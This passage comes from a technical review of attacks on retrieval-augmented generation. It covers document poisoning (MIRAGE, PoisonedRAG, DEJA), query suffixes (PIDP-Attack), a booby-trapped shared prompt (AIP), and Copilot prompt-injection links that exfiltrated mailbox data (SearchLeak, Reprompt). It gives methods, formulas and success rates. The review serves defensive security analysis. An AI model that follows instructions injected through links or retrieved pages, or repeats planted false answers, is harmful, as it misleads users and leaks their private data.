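| Whole document | FinQA | 40.5% | 42.7% | 17.3% | 16.8% |
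| Whole document | TiEBe | 89.7% | 17.5% | 15.7% | 11.8% |

One planted document was enough to change most answers about a chosen fact. MIRAGE did better than PoisonedRAG in every row, though the two were nearly tied on FinQA when the target was a whole document. PoisonedRAG normally needs the user's exact question. Chen and colleagues gave it some of MIRAGE's invented questions instead, and it still changed 39% to 83% of answers about a single fact. Much of the threat therefore comes from guessing the questions well, which an attacker can do with any capable language model. MIRAGE's later stages add to the threat.

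The researchers also built up the attack one part at a time on BioASQ. A simple version got its document retrieved for 47.2% of questions. Adding the six kinds of user raised retrieval only modestly, from 74.2% to 80.3%. Adding the final part, the score for misleading the generator, lowered retrieval to 75.7% but raised the overall success rate from 49.3% to 59.3%.

Retrieving more documents did not protect the system. When the number retrieved (k) rose from 5 to 20, the retriever returned the false document for 95.1% of questions instead of 75.7%, but the document changed a smaller share of answers once retrieved, so the attack's overall success rate stayed at about 60%. Adding correct documents to the corpus helped somewhat. With five instead of one, the false document changed 63.0% of answers once retrieved, down from 78.3%.

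MIRAGE's documents worked across different retrievers, unlike the gibberish from HotFlip. A document refined with one of OpenAI's embedding models still reached the top five results for 75.1% of questions when the retriever was bge-m3, an unrelated open model. Combining the main retriever with BM25 keyword search lowered the retrieval rate by only about two percentage points. This is probably because the documents discuss the right subject in ordinary language, which any good retriever should match to the question. The ordinary language also makes them hard to filter out, and GPT-4o mini caught only 2.6% of them when used as a detector.

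One result seems to conflict with the reproduction by Li and colleagues. Chen and colleagues also ran the method of Zhong and colleagues on a substitute retriever, and the resulting documents reached the victim retriever's top five for 66% of BioASQ questions. But once retrieved, these documents changed more than a third of the answers, so they must have contained the false claims as well as optimized tokens. This readable, on-topic text may explain why the victim's retriever returned them.

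In a small demonstration, the researchers put two false articles on a website they controlled and gave the pages to GPT-5 in its reasoning mode as possible search results. One article contradicted news reports about who was injured in a plane crash. GPT-5 identified the conflict but favored the false article, which cited invented official documents, and suggested that the genuine reports were early accounts. The test shows that such a page can mislead a capable model, but it does not show that a search engine would have found the page.

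### Leaving the question out of the document

In *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) tested more directly whether a poisoned document needs to contain the question. Their attack, DEJA, tries to produce what they call soft failures, fluent answers that discuss the subject without committing to anything. For each question, the attacker plants one document made up of the question, a linking passage that helps retrieval, and a passage that invents disagreement between sources. A language model repeatedly rewrites the last passage, guided by a score for how useful the resulting answers are.

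In a test on HotpotQA with Llama-2-7B as the generator, the full document caused soft failures for 80.77% of questions, and a version without the question caused them for 74.36%. These percentages fit a test set of 78 questions, in which case the difference is only five questions. Leaving out the linking passage lowered the rate more, to 70.51%.

The attacker still knew the question and used it to write the linking passage, so the test shows only that the document doesn't have to repeat the user's words, not that the attack works on a question nobody predicted. Zhang and colleagues provide some evidence about unpredicted wording. When they reworded the users' questions but left the DEJA documents unchanged, success fell from 96.7% to 91.3% on Natural Questions and by less on the two other datasets.

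### What "no knowledge of queries" means

Chen and colleagues say that MIRAGE's attacker has no prior knowledge of the wording or topic of users' queries. The attacker does start without a set of queries or categories, but still predicts queries by choosing a fact and imagining who will ask about it. MIRAGE's formula averages only over queries about that fact.

Predicting the questions was also easier in the experiments than it might be in practice. In the single-fact tests, the attacker didn't see the test question but knew its topic and correct answer, and the language model that invented the questions was given that answer and wrote questions that would lead to it. On BioASQ, where a question can have several relevant documents, the researchers chose the one most similar to the test question as the source document for the attack.

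The invented questions resembled the real ones. On BioASQ, the average cosine similarity between a test question and the questions invented for its fact was 0.82, compared with 0.43 for the closest set invented for another test. When the attacker started from a paraphrase of the source document, overall success fell from 59.3% to about 52%, so the attack doesn't require the exact document.

The attackers in this section have not seen the user's question, so they write their documents using other kinds of information. The kind they use affects how much control they have over the answer.

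| Attack | What the attacker uses instead of a user's future query | Control over the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | a large sample of earlier queries | very little |
| Li and colleagues, without queries | the passages of the corpus | none tested |
| DEJA, without the question in the document | nothing, because the attacker knows the question | can make the answer vague |
| MIRAGE, whole document | a source document | can falsify claims in that document |
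| MIRAGE, one fact | a source document and the correct answer | can choose a false answer |

MIRAGE's results suggest that an attack works much better when the attacker can predict which fact people will ask about. MIRAGE changed 59% to 96% of answers when the attacker knew which fact the question concerned, but 16% to 19% when the attacker knew only which document it concerned. Part of this drop must come from the difficulty of falsifying many claims in one text. But on TiEBe, most answers stayed correct even though the retriever returned the false document for 89.7% of questions, possibly because many questions concerned details that the attacker had not thought to change.

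## Why an outside attacker usually cannot change the query

Chen and colleagues designed MIRAGE for an attacker who never touches a user's query, partly because they think outsiders can rarely tamper with one. Chaturvedi, Bagwe and colleagues (2025) similarly call manipulating user queries "often infeasible in practice due to fixed or protected user inputs" in *AIP*. Gao, Sun and colleagues (2026) write in *BiRD* that directly accessing or manipulating queries is "often difficult".

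The claims differ in scope. Chen and colleagues' claim is about inserting a secret trigger into a query when the user asks it, in systems where people can ask about anything. Chaturvedi and colleagues' claim covers user queries in general, and Gao and colleagues' covers reading a query as well as changing it. All three groups use their claims to justify what they study. Chen and colleagues plant documents, Chaturvedi and colleagues attack through instructional prompts, and Gao and colleagues built a filter for poisoned documents.

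None of them measured how often an outsider could change a query. The experiments in *MIRAGE* and *AIP* show how well an attack works once the attacker has the access it needs, and those in *BiRD* test the filter. Gao and colleagues cite no source for their remark, but they expect attackers to prefer corpus poisoning because the corpus stays the same while queries keep changing. A planted document can keep working until someone removes it, whereas an altered query affects a single answer. This makes poisoning more efficient, but it doesn't show that changing a query is difficult. The corpus can change too. Chen and colleagues describe systems that continuously collect new documents from forums, code repositories and social media.

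### A risk analysis that lists query manipulation

*Adversarial Threat Vectors and Risk Mitigation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Ward and Harguess, 2025) seems to take the opposite view. It lists adversarial query manipulation as one of three prominent ways to attack RAG, along with prompt injection and data poisoning. Its example is a company's internal assistant that employees use to search policies, manuals and records.

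They score two threats by multiplying likelihood by impact. Poisoning, which includes tampering with training data as well as documents, scores 19.88, and disclosure of confidential information scores 19.5 (6.5 × 3). They rate both as high risks but don't score query manipulation separately. They discuss it mainly under disclosure, where an attacker words a prompt so that the system retrieves and reveals confidential material. The attacker needs only an account to do this, because they can use their own queries.

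Ward and Harguess's analysis therefore doesn't contradict the other three papers, which are about changing someone else's query. Its scores are judgements about a generic system and don't measure feasibility. Ward and Harguess call for live attack tests to find out how well their proposed defences would work.

### What earlier attacks required

Chaturvedi and colleagues also claim that earlier attacks on RAG "largely rely on manipulating user queries". Their introduction cites PoisonedRAG and BadRAG as examples. This is wrong for PoisonedRAG, by Zou and colleagues, in which the attacker chooses only the planted texts and leaves the user's question unchanged. Chaturvedi and colleagues correctly describe PoisonedRAG in their review of related work as an attack that puts fake documents into the knowledge base.

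They also describe TrojanRAG inconsistently, in one place as an attack that needs the ability to modify queries and in another as one that expects users to include the trigger by accident.

A fairer criticism of PoisonedRAG is that the attacker has to know the question in advance. Chen and colleagues distinguish knowing the question from changing it in a table that compares MIRAGE with earlier poisoning attacks. The counts below come from that table, which has 12 rows for 10 earlier methods because PoisonedRAG and a similar attack, HijackRAG, each have a white-box and a black-box version.

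| Requirement | Rows | Attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Tampering with the query | 3 | AgentPoison, BadRAG, TrojanRAG |
| Knowing the query's exact words | 6 | PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG (both versions), GARAG, PARADOX |
| Knowing the query's topic | 5 | AgentPoison, BadRAG, TrojanRAG, DIGA, the method of Zhong and colleagues |
| Gradients from the model | 7 | AgentPoison, BadRAG, TrojanRAG, LIAR, the method of Zhong and colleagues, PoisonedRAG and HijackRAG (white-box) |
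| Seeing the retriever's outputs | 1 | GARAG |
| Knowing other documents in the corpus | 2 | LIAR, PARADOX |

Eleven of the 12 rows require some knowledge of the query, eight require access to a model, and only three require tampering with the query. Three may be too many, because that classification fits AgentPoison better than the other two attacks. All three also need gradients and knowledge of the topic, so tampering is not their only demanding requirement.

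The table covers only poisoning attacks. It omits GGPP and DeRAG, which change only the query, so it can't show what share of all attacks on RAG rely on query manipulation. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) provides a broader count. In this survey, data poisoning is the largest category of RAG security research, at 28.4%, followed by general defence frameworks, at 14.9%. The survey doesn't count query manipulation separately, because its "adversarial attacks" category includes small changes to both a system's inputs and its documents. But both counts make it unlikely that earlier attacks relied mainly on changing queries.

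This mistake about earlier research doesn't affect the claim about feasibility, because an outsider may be unable to change a query even if few published attacks depend on changing it.

### Fixed and protected inputs

Chaturvedi and colleagues do not define "fixed" or "protected". The most natural reading is that a query is fixed when the application supplies it, through a form, a button or a scheduled job, instead of letting the user write it. On the same reading, a query is protected when it is sent in an authenticated session, where the server has checked who the user is, and the server assembles the final text for the retriever.

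A query can be protected without being fixed, as when a customer logs in and types a question. It can also be fixed but unprotected. For example, a public web page may have a button for a standard question but send the question's text in a form that software on the user's computer can edit.

A well-designed fixed input can rule out some kinds of tampering. Suppose the button sends only the number 7, and the server looks up question 7 in its own list. Malicious software in the browser could change the 7 to an 8 and get the answer to a different question, but it couldn't add words to the text that the retriever reads.

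But fixed wording also helps an attacker because it is predictable. *Machine Against the RAG* (2024), a paper on jamming attacks, describes two situations in which an attacker can expect certain queries. People may use a RAG system to fill in standardized questionnaires, or developers may build a fixed set of phrasings into the system, a practice the paper calls common. An attacker who learns the phrasing can plant a document written for it, as in PoisonedRAG.

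Encryption between the user's device and the server stops someone on the same network from reading or editing the query. It doesn't stop software on the device or the server from doing so, because that software handles the text before encryption or after decryption.

### Getting write access

The claim that an outsider can't change the query combines three kinds of argument: that the attacker has no means of doing it, that someone would notice, and that the attacker would have an easier way to get the same result. Only the first kind shows that tampering is infeasible.

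The simplest argument is that the attacker isn't the user, so an attacker who types a misleading query affects only their own answer. TrojanRAG describes an attacker who can still do harm by spreading the false answers as rumours, but that doesn't make it any easier to tamper with other people's queries.

To change the query, an attacker must be able to write to the victim's session, which an ordinary outsider cannot do. Publishing a web page or opening an account on the same service gives no access to the text another person types. An outsider would first have to break into something such as the victim's device or the operator's server.

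*PIDP-Attack* (2026) assumes that the attacker already has the access needed to change the user's query. The attacker adds a short suffix to the query through a compromised plugin or through software that relays requests to the server, without the user's cooperation, and also plants a few passages in the corpus. The paper doesn't estimate how many attackers could get this access. The premise that an attacker cannot change the query therefore holds only for those who don't control any part of the path between the user and the retriever.

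### Preparing the text in time

GGPP and DeRAG need a separate search for each query, so an attacker who intercepted a question would have to delay it while the search ran. Wang and Yu allowed up to 120 rounds of search per query when they measured DeRAG's effect on answers.

If the application uses fixed questions, the attacker may know the wording weeks in advance and can prepare the text before anyone asks. The attacker in *PIDP-Attack* doesn't need to know the query, because the suffix added to it is not tied to one question. But the suffix works together with planted passages, so the attacker needs access to both the query and the corpus. The time needed to optimize text therefore seriously hinders attacks tailored to an unpredictable query, but not query manipulation in general.

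### Surviving changes to the query

Even if the attacker inserts the text in time, the retriever may not receive it in that form. Some systems rewrite the query with a language model before the search, others translate it into the documents' language, and others split a complicated question into simpler ones. Each step can remove the added text, change it or separate it from the rest of the question.

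Researchers have mostly studied query rewriting as a defence against planted documents, but it does little against them. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the BioASQ test questions and left the planted documents unchanged. The table shows the share of all tests in which the attack changed the answer, calculated as before by multiplying their retrieval and answer rates.

| Attack | Retrieved, original question | Retrieved, paraphrase | Changed the answer, original question | Changed the answer, paraphrase |
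|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRAGE | 75.7% | 74.3% | 59.3% | 55.8% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 69.6% | 68.9% | 39.2% | 37.9% |
| PARADOX | 38.8% | 37.1% | 25.2% | 23.3% |
| Planted instruction | 59.6% | 58.7% | 23.2% | 21.9% |
| Method of Zhong and colleagues | 66.0% | 63.7% | 24.8% | 20.1% |

Paraphrasing lowered retrieval by less than three percentage points for every attack. *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier* (2026) reports similar results for documents that carry hidden instructions. Across 11 datasets, paraphrasing typically reduced their retrieval by less than 10%, and attackers who anticipated it could make up the loss. In Zhang and colleagues' DEJA experiments, the retriever still returned the planted documents more than 93% of the time on every dataset.

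These results don't show that an attack through text added to the query would survive rewriting equally well. The experiments paraphrased clean questions and left the attacker's documents unchanged. A paraphrase keeps the question's meaning, which the planted documents match. When the attacker's text is in the query, the rewriting step changes that text, and a model asked to produce a clear question may well drop a string of odd tokens.

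In the earlier example with passages A and B, the rewriting only needs to remove the prefix, which had changed the query from (1, 0) to (0.6, 0.8) and so made B rank first.

| Effect of rewriting | Query embedding | A (correct) | B (target) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the prefix intact | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| Undoes half of the turn | (0.89, 0.45) | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| Removes the prefix | (1, 0) | 0.96 | 0.60 |

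With k = 1, undoing half of the turn is enough to defeat the attack.

The closest thing to a direct test is an experiment by Chaturvedi and colleagues on instructional prompts, which also reach the retriever along with the query. They changed one to five randomly chosen words in a manipulated prompt. The attack's success rate on a medical dataset fell from 95.2% to 83.3% after one change and to about 76% after five, so added text can still work after some editing. But this prompt was fluent and had matching documents in the corpus, and random changes to a few words are milder than a full rewrite. The result is therefore weak evidence about prefixes like those of GGPP.

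Rewriting is also an unreliable safeguard, because an operator may have good reasons not to use it. In *Not All Queries Need Rewriting* (2026), rewriting financial questions with a language model made retrieval about 8% worse. A cautious instruction to keep all technical terms harmed 23.6% of queries, and an instruction to expand and clarify freely harmed 42.4%. An operator who saw such results might rewrite only some queries or none.

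Systems that break a question into smaller searches are even less predictable. Jang and colleagues saw drift after ordinary rewordings, which suggests that added text could disrupt the answer even if it failed to retrieve the attacker's chosen passage.

None of these papers surveys deployed systems, so they don't establish how common rewriting, translation or splitting is in practice. An attacker inside the server might also insert the text after these steps, which would then offer no protection. An outside attacker could search for text that survives rewriting, but would have to run every candidate through a rewriting model as well as a retriever. This would add considerable work to a method like DeRAG, which already needs hundreds of trials.

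### Avoiding notice

A user who sees strange words in their own question will probably delete them or report a fault. A compromised browser plugin might add such words in the text box, where the user can see them, but software on the server can change the query while the user's screen still shows what they typed.

The user may still notice a bad answer. In the GGPP example of the two Nobel laureates, someone who knows the subject would spot the mistake, but someone who asked because they didn't know the answer might not. Users who do notice may assume the language model made an ordinary error.

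The operator has better means of detecting tampering. Ward and Harguess recommend recording every request, retrieval query and output with a time and a session number. An operator could use these records to compare the text that arrived from the user with the text that went to the retriever, which would reveal tampering between those two points. The comparison would miss tampering on the user's own device, because the server would receive only the altered query. It would also be harder if the system rewrites queries, because the two texts would then differ even without tampering.

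The risk of discovery may deter an attacker who needs many successful attempts, but it matters much less to one who only needs one person to receive a wrong answer.

### Easier uses of the same access

An attacker who controls software between the user and the RAG system can often rewrite the answer instead of changing the query, because a program that relays questions to the server usually relays the answers back too. This is simpler because it requires no search for unusual tokens and doesn't depend on which documents the retriever picks.

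*In RAG We Trust?* (2026) studies a different attacker, who sits between the retriever and the generator. This attacker rewrites the retrieved passages through a compromised cache or serving layer, or edits them in the document store, but cannot change which passages the system retrieves. They can give the generator a false statement directly, whereas an attacker who changes the query has to find a suitable passage in the corpus or plant one.

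An attacker might still choose to change the query because they control only a component that handles incoming text. An answer the system generates from a real but irrelevant document may also look more authentic than one the attacker writes, especially if it has a genuine citation. And with a suffix that works on many questions, the attacker wouldn't need to write a plausible false answer to each one.

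These considerations apply only to an attacker who can already manipulate the query. Manipulation is therefore feasible for that attacker, but the considerations show that it is often a poor use of the attacker's access.

### Why the obstacles are not independent

The obstacles to changing the query are not necessarily independent, so an attacker's chances of overcoming each one cannot simply be multiplied. Suppose an attacker had a one in ten chance each of getting write access, having the text ready in time, getting it past any rewriting and avoiding notice. If the four were independent, the chance of doing all of them would be 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000.

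But the same access can overcome several obstacles at once. Someone who controls the right component on the server can read every query, insert text after the rewriting step and leave the user's screen unchanged. If everyone who got write access also got past the other three obstacles, the chance of getting past all four would be one in ten. The actual chance depends on which component the attacker controls, and none of the papers estimates it.

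Lack of write access is therefore the main reason an outsider can't change the query, and where it applies, no other argument is needed. The other obstacles may add effort and risk for an attacker who has write access, but they don't guarantee that the attack will fail.

### Three systems compared

The balance between these arguments depends on the system's design. The table compares three imagined systems: a support chatbot, a clinical tool and a reporting job. In each, an outsider who has not broken into anything cannot change the query.

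| | Support chatbot | Clinical tool | Reporting job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies the question | the customer | the application | whoever set up the job |
| Can an attacker predict it? | only roughly | yes, if they learn the preset wording | yes, if they learn the stored wording |
| How could the operator detect a change? | by comparing records from different stages | by checking the question against an approved list | by checking the stored question against an approved copy |
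| How long does one change last? | one answer | one answer, or until someone corrects the list | until someone corrects the stored question |

Most outsiders cannot change the queries sent to the support chatbot, and the rest would seldom find it worth the effort. Customers log in to a company's website and type questions in their own words. An attacker who infected one customer's computer could change that customer's questions, but would not know in advance how they were worded. The chatbot may also rewrite questions, because a follow-up such as "does it cover the controller too?" lacks the context needed for retrieval. The attacker could probably gain more by stealing the customer's password. Taking over the chatbot's server would affect every customer, but it would also let the attacker change the answers directly, leaving little reason to change the queries.

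The clinical tool lets a nurse choose from a list of preset questions, such as whether two drugs interact, and the hospital's server fills in the names of the drugs. If the nurse's computer sends only the number of the question and the patient's record number, malicious software on it cannot add words to the query. Someone who could edit a question on the server could affect every patient for whom staff ask it. But the hospital knows exactly what each question should say, so it can quite easily reject any query that differs from the approved wording in anything but the drug names. The operator of a free-text chatbot has no approved wording to compare queries against. The preset wording would still help an attacker who could get a document into the hospital's collection.

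A scheduled reporting job might ask the same question every Monday, such as what customers complained about last week, and email the answer to managers. Nobody types the question, so an outsider has no user session to break into and can't change the query. An employee who can edit the job's settings could change it, and would have a week to prepare the new query. The managers see only the finished report and might not notice the change for months. One edit would affect every later report, so query manipulation could be well worth the effort for the employee.

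Even without access to the job's settings, the same employee could try to block the answer by planting a document, since the weekly question is predictable and the complaints database may accept new entries from many people. *Machine Against the RAG* gives the example of a bad employee who wants to suppress answers about customer complaints in this way. The attacker in that paper can add documents and edit their own, but cannot remove anyone else's.

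## When someone other than the user can change the query

An attacker who controls software between the user and the retriever can add the same text to every query. *PIDP-Attack* tests this in combination with passages the attacker has planted in the corpus. The attacker doesn't need to know what anyone will ask, because the added text makes the system answer a question the attacker chose in advance instead of the user's.

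### One suffix for every query

The attacker starts with a target question S and a wrong answer t. In the paper's example, S asks who directed the film *Inception*, and t is Michael Bay. A language model writes passages that support the wrong answer. Each passage begins with S, much as PoisonedRAG's passages begin with the question they target. When a user sends a query, the attacker's software appends a suffix δ, which contains S and tells the generator to answer it. The attacker wants to maximize

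E_{q ~ Q} 1[ t appears in F(q ⊕ δ, R_k(q ⊕ δ, D ∪ Γ)) ]

where Q stands for whatever users ask and Γ for the planted passages. The suffix appears twice in the formula because it affects both retrieval and generation. It moves the query's embedding toward the planted passages, and the generator then reads it as an instruction.

Suppose the planted passage has the embedding (0, 1) and two users ask unrelated questions. The corpus holds passages A, B and C from the earlier example.

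| Query without suffix | Best genuine passage | Planted passage | Query with suffix | Best genuine passage | Planted passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.96 (A) | 0.00 | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 (B) | 0.96 |
| (−0.8, 0.6) | 0.96 (C) | 0.60 | (−0.28, 0.96) | 0.94 (C) | 0.96 |

When the system retrieves only one passage (k = 1), the suffix makes it retrieve the planted passage for both users. If k were 2, a genuine passage would also reach the generator, so the attacker tries to plant as many passages as the system retrieves.

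The researchers say an attacker could realistically control a plugin, a reverse proxy (a server that passes requests on to another server) or middleware that records or rewrites requests. To support this, they cite a benchmark of instructions hidden in outside content, not a report of a compromised plugin or proxy. They did not test the attack on a live system.

### What the 45.8% and the 98.1% measure

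The paper's comparison table gives an average success rate of 45.8% for the suffix alone and 98.1% for the suffix combined with planted passages, but the two figures define success differently. The combined attack counted as a success only if the response contained the attacker's wrong answer. For the suffix alone, the response needed just one significant word from the target question, so a correct answer could also count as a success.

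| Attack, as the PIDP researchers ran it | Planted passages | What counted as success | Generators | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIDP suffix alone | none | the wrong answer or a word from the target question | 3 | 45.8% |
| GCG suffix | none | the wrong answer | 8 | 3.1% |
| GGPP prefix | written for each query | the wrong answer | 8 | 82.9% |
| PoisonedRAG | written for each query | the wrong answer | 8 | 92.0% |
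| PIDP-Attack | one set for all queries | the wrong answer | 8 | 98.1% |

GCG searches for a string of tokens that pushes a language model toward a chosen response. Its 3.1% is the only result under the strict measure for changing the query alone, and it comes from a different suffix. Planting passages therefore probably helps more than the increase from 45.8% to 98.1% would indicate, at least for an attacker who wants one particular wrong answer, since an unpoisoned corpus is unlikely to contain that answer.

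The 45.8% also averages very uneven results. On Natural Questions, the suffix alone succeeded on 90% of queries with Llama 3.1 8B and 2% with Qwen2.5-7B. An attacker who only wants to keep people from getting their answers might not need planted passages on some systems, but couldn't rely on the suffix alone everywhere.

The researchers reran the earlier attacks in their own setting, with Contriever as the retriever and k = 5. Their version of GGPP also planted passages for each query, which the original attack doesn't do, so the 82.9% is weak evidence of how GGPP performs as Hu and colleagues designed it. The comparison with PoisonedRAG is also uneven, because PoisonedRAG had a separate wrong answer for each query, while PIDP-Attack used one target question per dataset. PIDP-Attack's 98.1% therefore depends on only three target questions, one of which asks for the date of Groundhog Day.

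The two attacks also suit different aims. PoisonedRAG gives the user a false answer to their own question, which they may believe. In the PIDP example, a user asks which acts were passed in 2010 and gets the name of a film director, which almost anyone would notice is wrong. The PIDP attack therefore seems better suited to disrupting a service or displaying a message than to deceiving people.

PIDP-Attack can fail because the planted passages don't rank high enough, because genuine passages dilute them, or because the generator ignores them. On MS MARCO, the success rate was about 30% with one planted passage and above 90% with five. Raising k from 5 to 10 lowered the success rate from 97% to 82% with Qwen2.5-7B. It was close to zero for some safety-focused models, which refused to answer under every attack. The main results leave these models out, so the 98.1% applies only to generators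 that tend to follow instructions. According to the paper, an operator could weaken the attack by removing odd suffixes or by checking where new documents come from.

### A shared prompt that users adopt

Chaturvedi and colleagues showed how an attacker can get text into the query without controlling any of the user's software. In their attack, AIP, the attacker publishes a helpful-looking instructional prompt on a site such as GitHub or Reddit, and users attach it to their own questions. One of their prompts asks for affordable medicines that don't compromise on quality. If a question is about parasites, the prompt's wording helps the retriever find planted documents that promote a particular drug. On other subjects, the prompt is supposed to work as described.

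The attacker prepares the prompt and the documents in three stages. In the first, a language model generates an unusual but natural-sounding phrase and inserts it into both the prompt and the documents. It keeps revising the phrase until the prompt is fluent enough and still close to its original meaning.

The second stage collects different wordings of the questions users might ask. The attacker adds a new wording only if its cosine similarity to every wording already in the set is below a threshold. This should stop the attack from depending on one wording.

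In the third stage, a genetic algorithm swaps words in the prompt and documents for synonyms, combines the best versions and repeats. It maximizes

λ₁f₁ − λ₂f₂ + λ₃f₃

where f₁ is the average similarity between the planted documents and the targeted questions with the prompt attached, f₂ is the similarity between genuine documents and those same questions, and f₃ is the similarity between genuine documents and questions on other subjects, again with the prompt attached. The λs are weights. If they all equal 1, a version with f₁ = 0.90, f₂ = 0.50 and f₃ = 0.70 scores 1.10. Raising f₁ to 0.95 would not be worthwhile if f₃ fell to 0.40, because the total would drop to 0.85. The f₃ term protects the prompt's usefulness, which gives people a reason to keep using it.

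The experiments used collections of medical, shopping and film questions, with five planted documents and k = 5.

| Dataset | Entries | AIP | AIP without the third stage | Best of four earlier attacks | Accuracy on other subjects, before and during AIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedSquad | 12,800 | 95.2% | 71.4% | 28.6% | 44.4% → 60.3% |
| AmazonQA | 65,141 | 91.7% | 41.2% | 71.4% | 38.1% → 44.1% |
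| MoviesQA | 84,459 | 93.6% | 71.4% | 76.2% | 34.9% → 39.7% |

The best result, 95.23% on MedSquad, is an average over three prompts that each promoted a different medicine. On other subjects, the prompts also produced better answers than questions that only included a keyword such as "cost-effective", so a user who tested one would find that it helped.

These rates come from a narrow test. A language model produced the test questions by rewording a base question, and the percentages for single prompts are consistent with a set of only 21 questions. Chaturvedi and colleagues also had a language model adapt the three collections to the prompts, so it is unclear how well the attack would work in an ordinary corpus. Small differences in wording sometimes affected the result. Questions that asked for a "medication" always triggered the attack, but some that asked for a "medicine" did not. The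 test also put the earlier attacks at a disadvantage. For example, TrojanRAG depends on a retriever that the attacker has trained, but Chaturvedi and colleagues left out this training.

### Whether AIP avoids changing the query

In AIP's threat model, users add a prompt written by the attacker to their queries without knowing its purpose. The formulas for f₁, f₂ and f₃ embed this prompt and the question together, so the retriever searches with the attacker's text as well as the user's. Chaturvedi and colleagues say that AIP works without modifying user queries, but this is true only of the question itself. AIP changes what reaches the retriever without the attacker having to break into the user's session.

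An operator could have the application search with the question alone and give the template only to the generator. The template then couldn't influence which documents the retriever selects. Separating the template from the question is easy when a developer builds the template into an application, but harder when a user pastes both into the same box.

AIP also requires access to the corpus, which Chaturvedi and colleagues acknowledge an attacker may not have in a closed system. For the attack to work, the same person has to use the attacker's prompt, ask about the attacker's subject and search the poisoned corpus. Suppose one in a hundred users of a poisoned system adopts the prompt, and one in fifty of their questions is about parasites. At a success rate of 95.23%, the attack would affect about two queries in 10,000. If the developer copied the prompt into the product, every user would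 have it, and the attack would affect about 190 queries in 10,000. An attacker would therefore gain far more by deceiving one developer than by deceiving individual users.

### Links that fill in the question

Many assistants accept a question in a web address. Clicking a link to that address opens the assistant with the question already in the input box, and some assistants submit it immediately. Whoever wrote the link therefore controls the query, which the assistant handles in the session of the person who clicked.

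Companies already use such links to influence assistants. Microsoft (2026) reviewed links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found about 50 different prompts meant to plant a recommendation. They came from 31 companies, all real businesses. Many of the prompts were behind "Summarize with AI" buttons. These prompts contained a request to summarize a page and an instruction to remember the company as a trusted source. Free tools let any website add such a button.

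Microsoft counted attempts rather than successes. The prompts' effect varied by assistant and over time, and some previously reported behaviours no longer worked in Copilot, Microsoft's assistant. The prompts target the assistant's memory, which stores facts and preferences for use in later conversations, rather than a shared corpus. If the assistant saves the instruction, one click can influence many later answers, whereas an altered query normally affects only one.

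*SearchLeak* (2026), by the data security company Varonis, demonstrates another harmful link. It targets the search function of Microsoft 365 Copilot Enterprise, which looks through a company's emails, meetings and files. It is the closest of these cases to an attack on RAG, because the attacker's text controls a search of private documents. When a victim clicked the link, Copilot treated the text in the link's address as instructions, searched the victim's mailbox and put the subject line of an email into the address of an image. The browser requested the image through Bing, Microsoft's search engine, and Bing's server passed the subject line to the attacker's server when it tried to fetch the image. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and fixed it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that the numerical severity scores were lower, 6.5 from Microsoft and 7.5 from the US National Vulnerability Database,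 and that the attack was a proof of concept, with no sign that anyone had used it.

Varonis' *Reprompt* describes a similar attack on Copilot Personal, the consumer version. According to The Next Web, Varonis reported it to Microsoft in August 2025, and Microsoft patched it in January 2026. In Varonis' *CoSnitch*, an undocumented setting in the link made Copilot run the attacker's prompt as soon as the page loaded. According to United Nations University, a Copilot link ordinarily only fills in the message, and the user must then press Enter. This seems to conflict with *Reprompt*, in which an ordinary link ran the prompt at once, but Microsoft may have added the Enter step after that attack.

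| Case | What the link was meant to do | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Summarize with AI" buttons | make an assistant favour a company | observed in use, success not measured | Microsoft added protections to Copilot |
| Reprompt | send personal information to the attacker | demonstrated by Varonis | patched in January 2026 |
| SearchLeak | search company data and send it to the attacker | demonstrated by Varonis | fixed by June 2026 |
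| CoSnitch | run a prompt without confirmation and send data out | demonstrated by Varonis, no known use by attackers | patched in August 2026 |

These cases weaken the claim that outsiders can't reach the query. The attacker only needs the victim to click a link, and doesn't need malicious software on the victim's device or access to the server. But the link supplies a new query instead of editing one the user has typed. Someone who opens the assistant and asks their own question is unaffected, unless an earlier link has left something in the assistant's memory.

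A link would also remove two of the main obstacles to an attack like GGPP. The attacker would know the exact words of the question, having written it, and could spend days searching for a prefix before sending the link. A button offering to ask an assistant about a product could contain an ordinary question with a few added tokens, though the user might notice the strange words in the input box. Neither Microsoft nor Varonis reports such an attempt, and all three Varonis demonstrations aimed to steal data, not to mislead the victim.

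### Altered browsers and plugins

To change a question after the user has typed it, an attacker needs something that can act before the search runs. A browser extension with permission to read and edit the assistant's page could do this, and so could the compromised plugin in *PIDP-Attack*. There is much less evidence of such attacks than of attacks through links. Microsoft advises people to avoid third-party tools that might add their own instructions, but all the cases it found used links, and the Varonis attacks needed no plugin.

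An extension would give an attacker more control than a link. It could wait for a question on a chosen subject and alter only that question. But it could probably also rewrite the answers on the page, which would often be simpler.

### Agents that write their own queries

An agent often searches several times to answer one request, and it writes the later queries after reading the results of the earlier ones:

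q_{n+1} = A(q, c_1, …, c_n)

Here q is the user's request, A is the agent, and c_1 to c_n are the texts it has read so far. Anyone who wrote one of those texts may influence the next query, even though the user's request stays the same.

Suppose a user asks an agent to compare two suppliers. The agent reads a web page where an attacker falsely claims that one supplier has changed its name, and then searches for the new name. The attacker has also planted a document about that name, which the retriever is likely to return because no genuine document mentions it. The attacker has chosen words in the retriever's query without changing the user's request. The new name resembles an artificial trigger, except that the agent inserts it rather than the user or an intruder.

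The nearest demonstration is part of Reprompt. The link told Copilot to fetch an address on the attacker's server, and the server's reply contained the next instruction. Varonis chained several of these instructions, including ones to give the user's location and summarize their last conversation. Each reply could depend on what Copilot had already revealed. Copilot's protection against leaks applied only to the first web request, so later ones got through. Inspecting the link would not have shown what the attacker would ask for next.

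Reprompt shows that text from outside can determine an assistant's next steps, as the supplier example requires. But the attacker had already supplied the opening prompt, so the demonstration doesn't show how easily a page could redirect an agent working on a genuine request. It also didn't involve planted documents or false answers.

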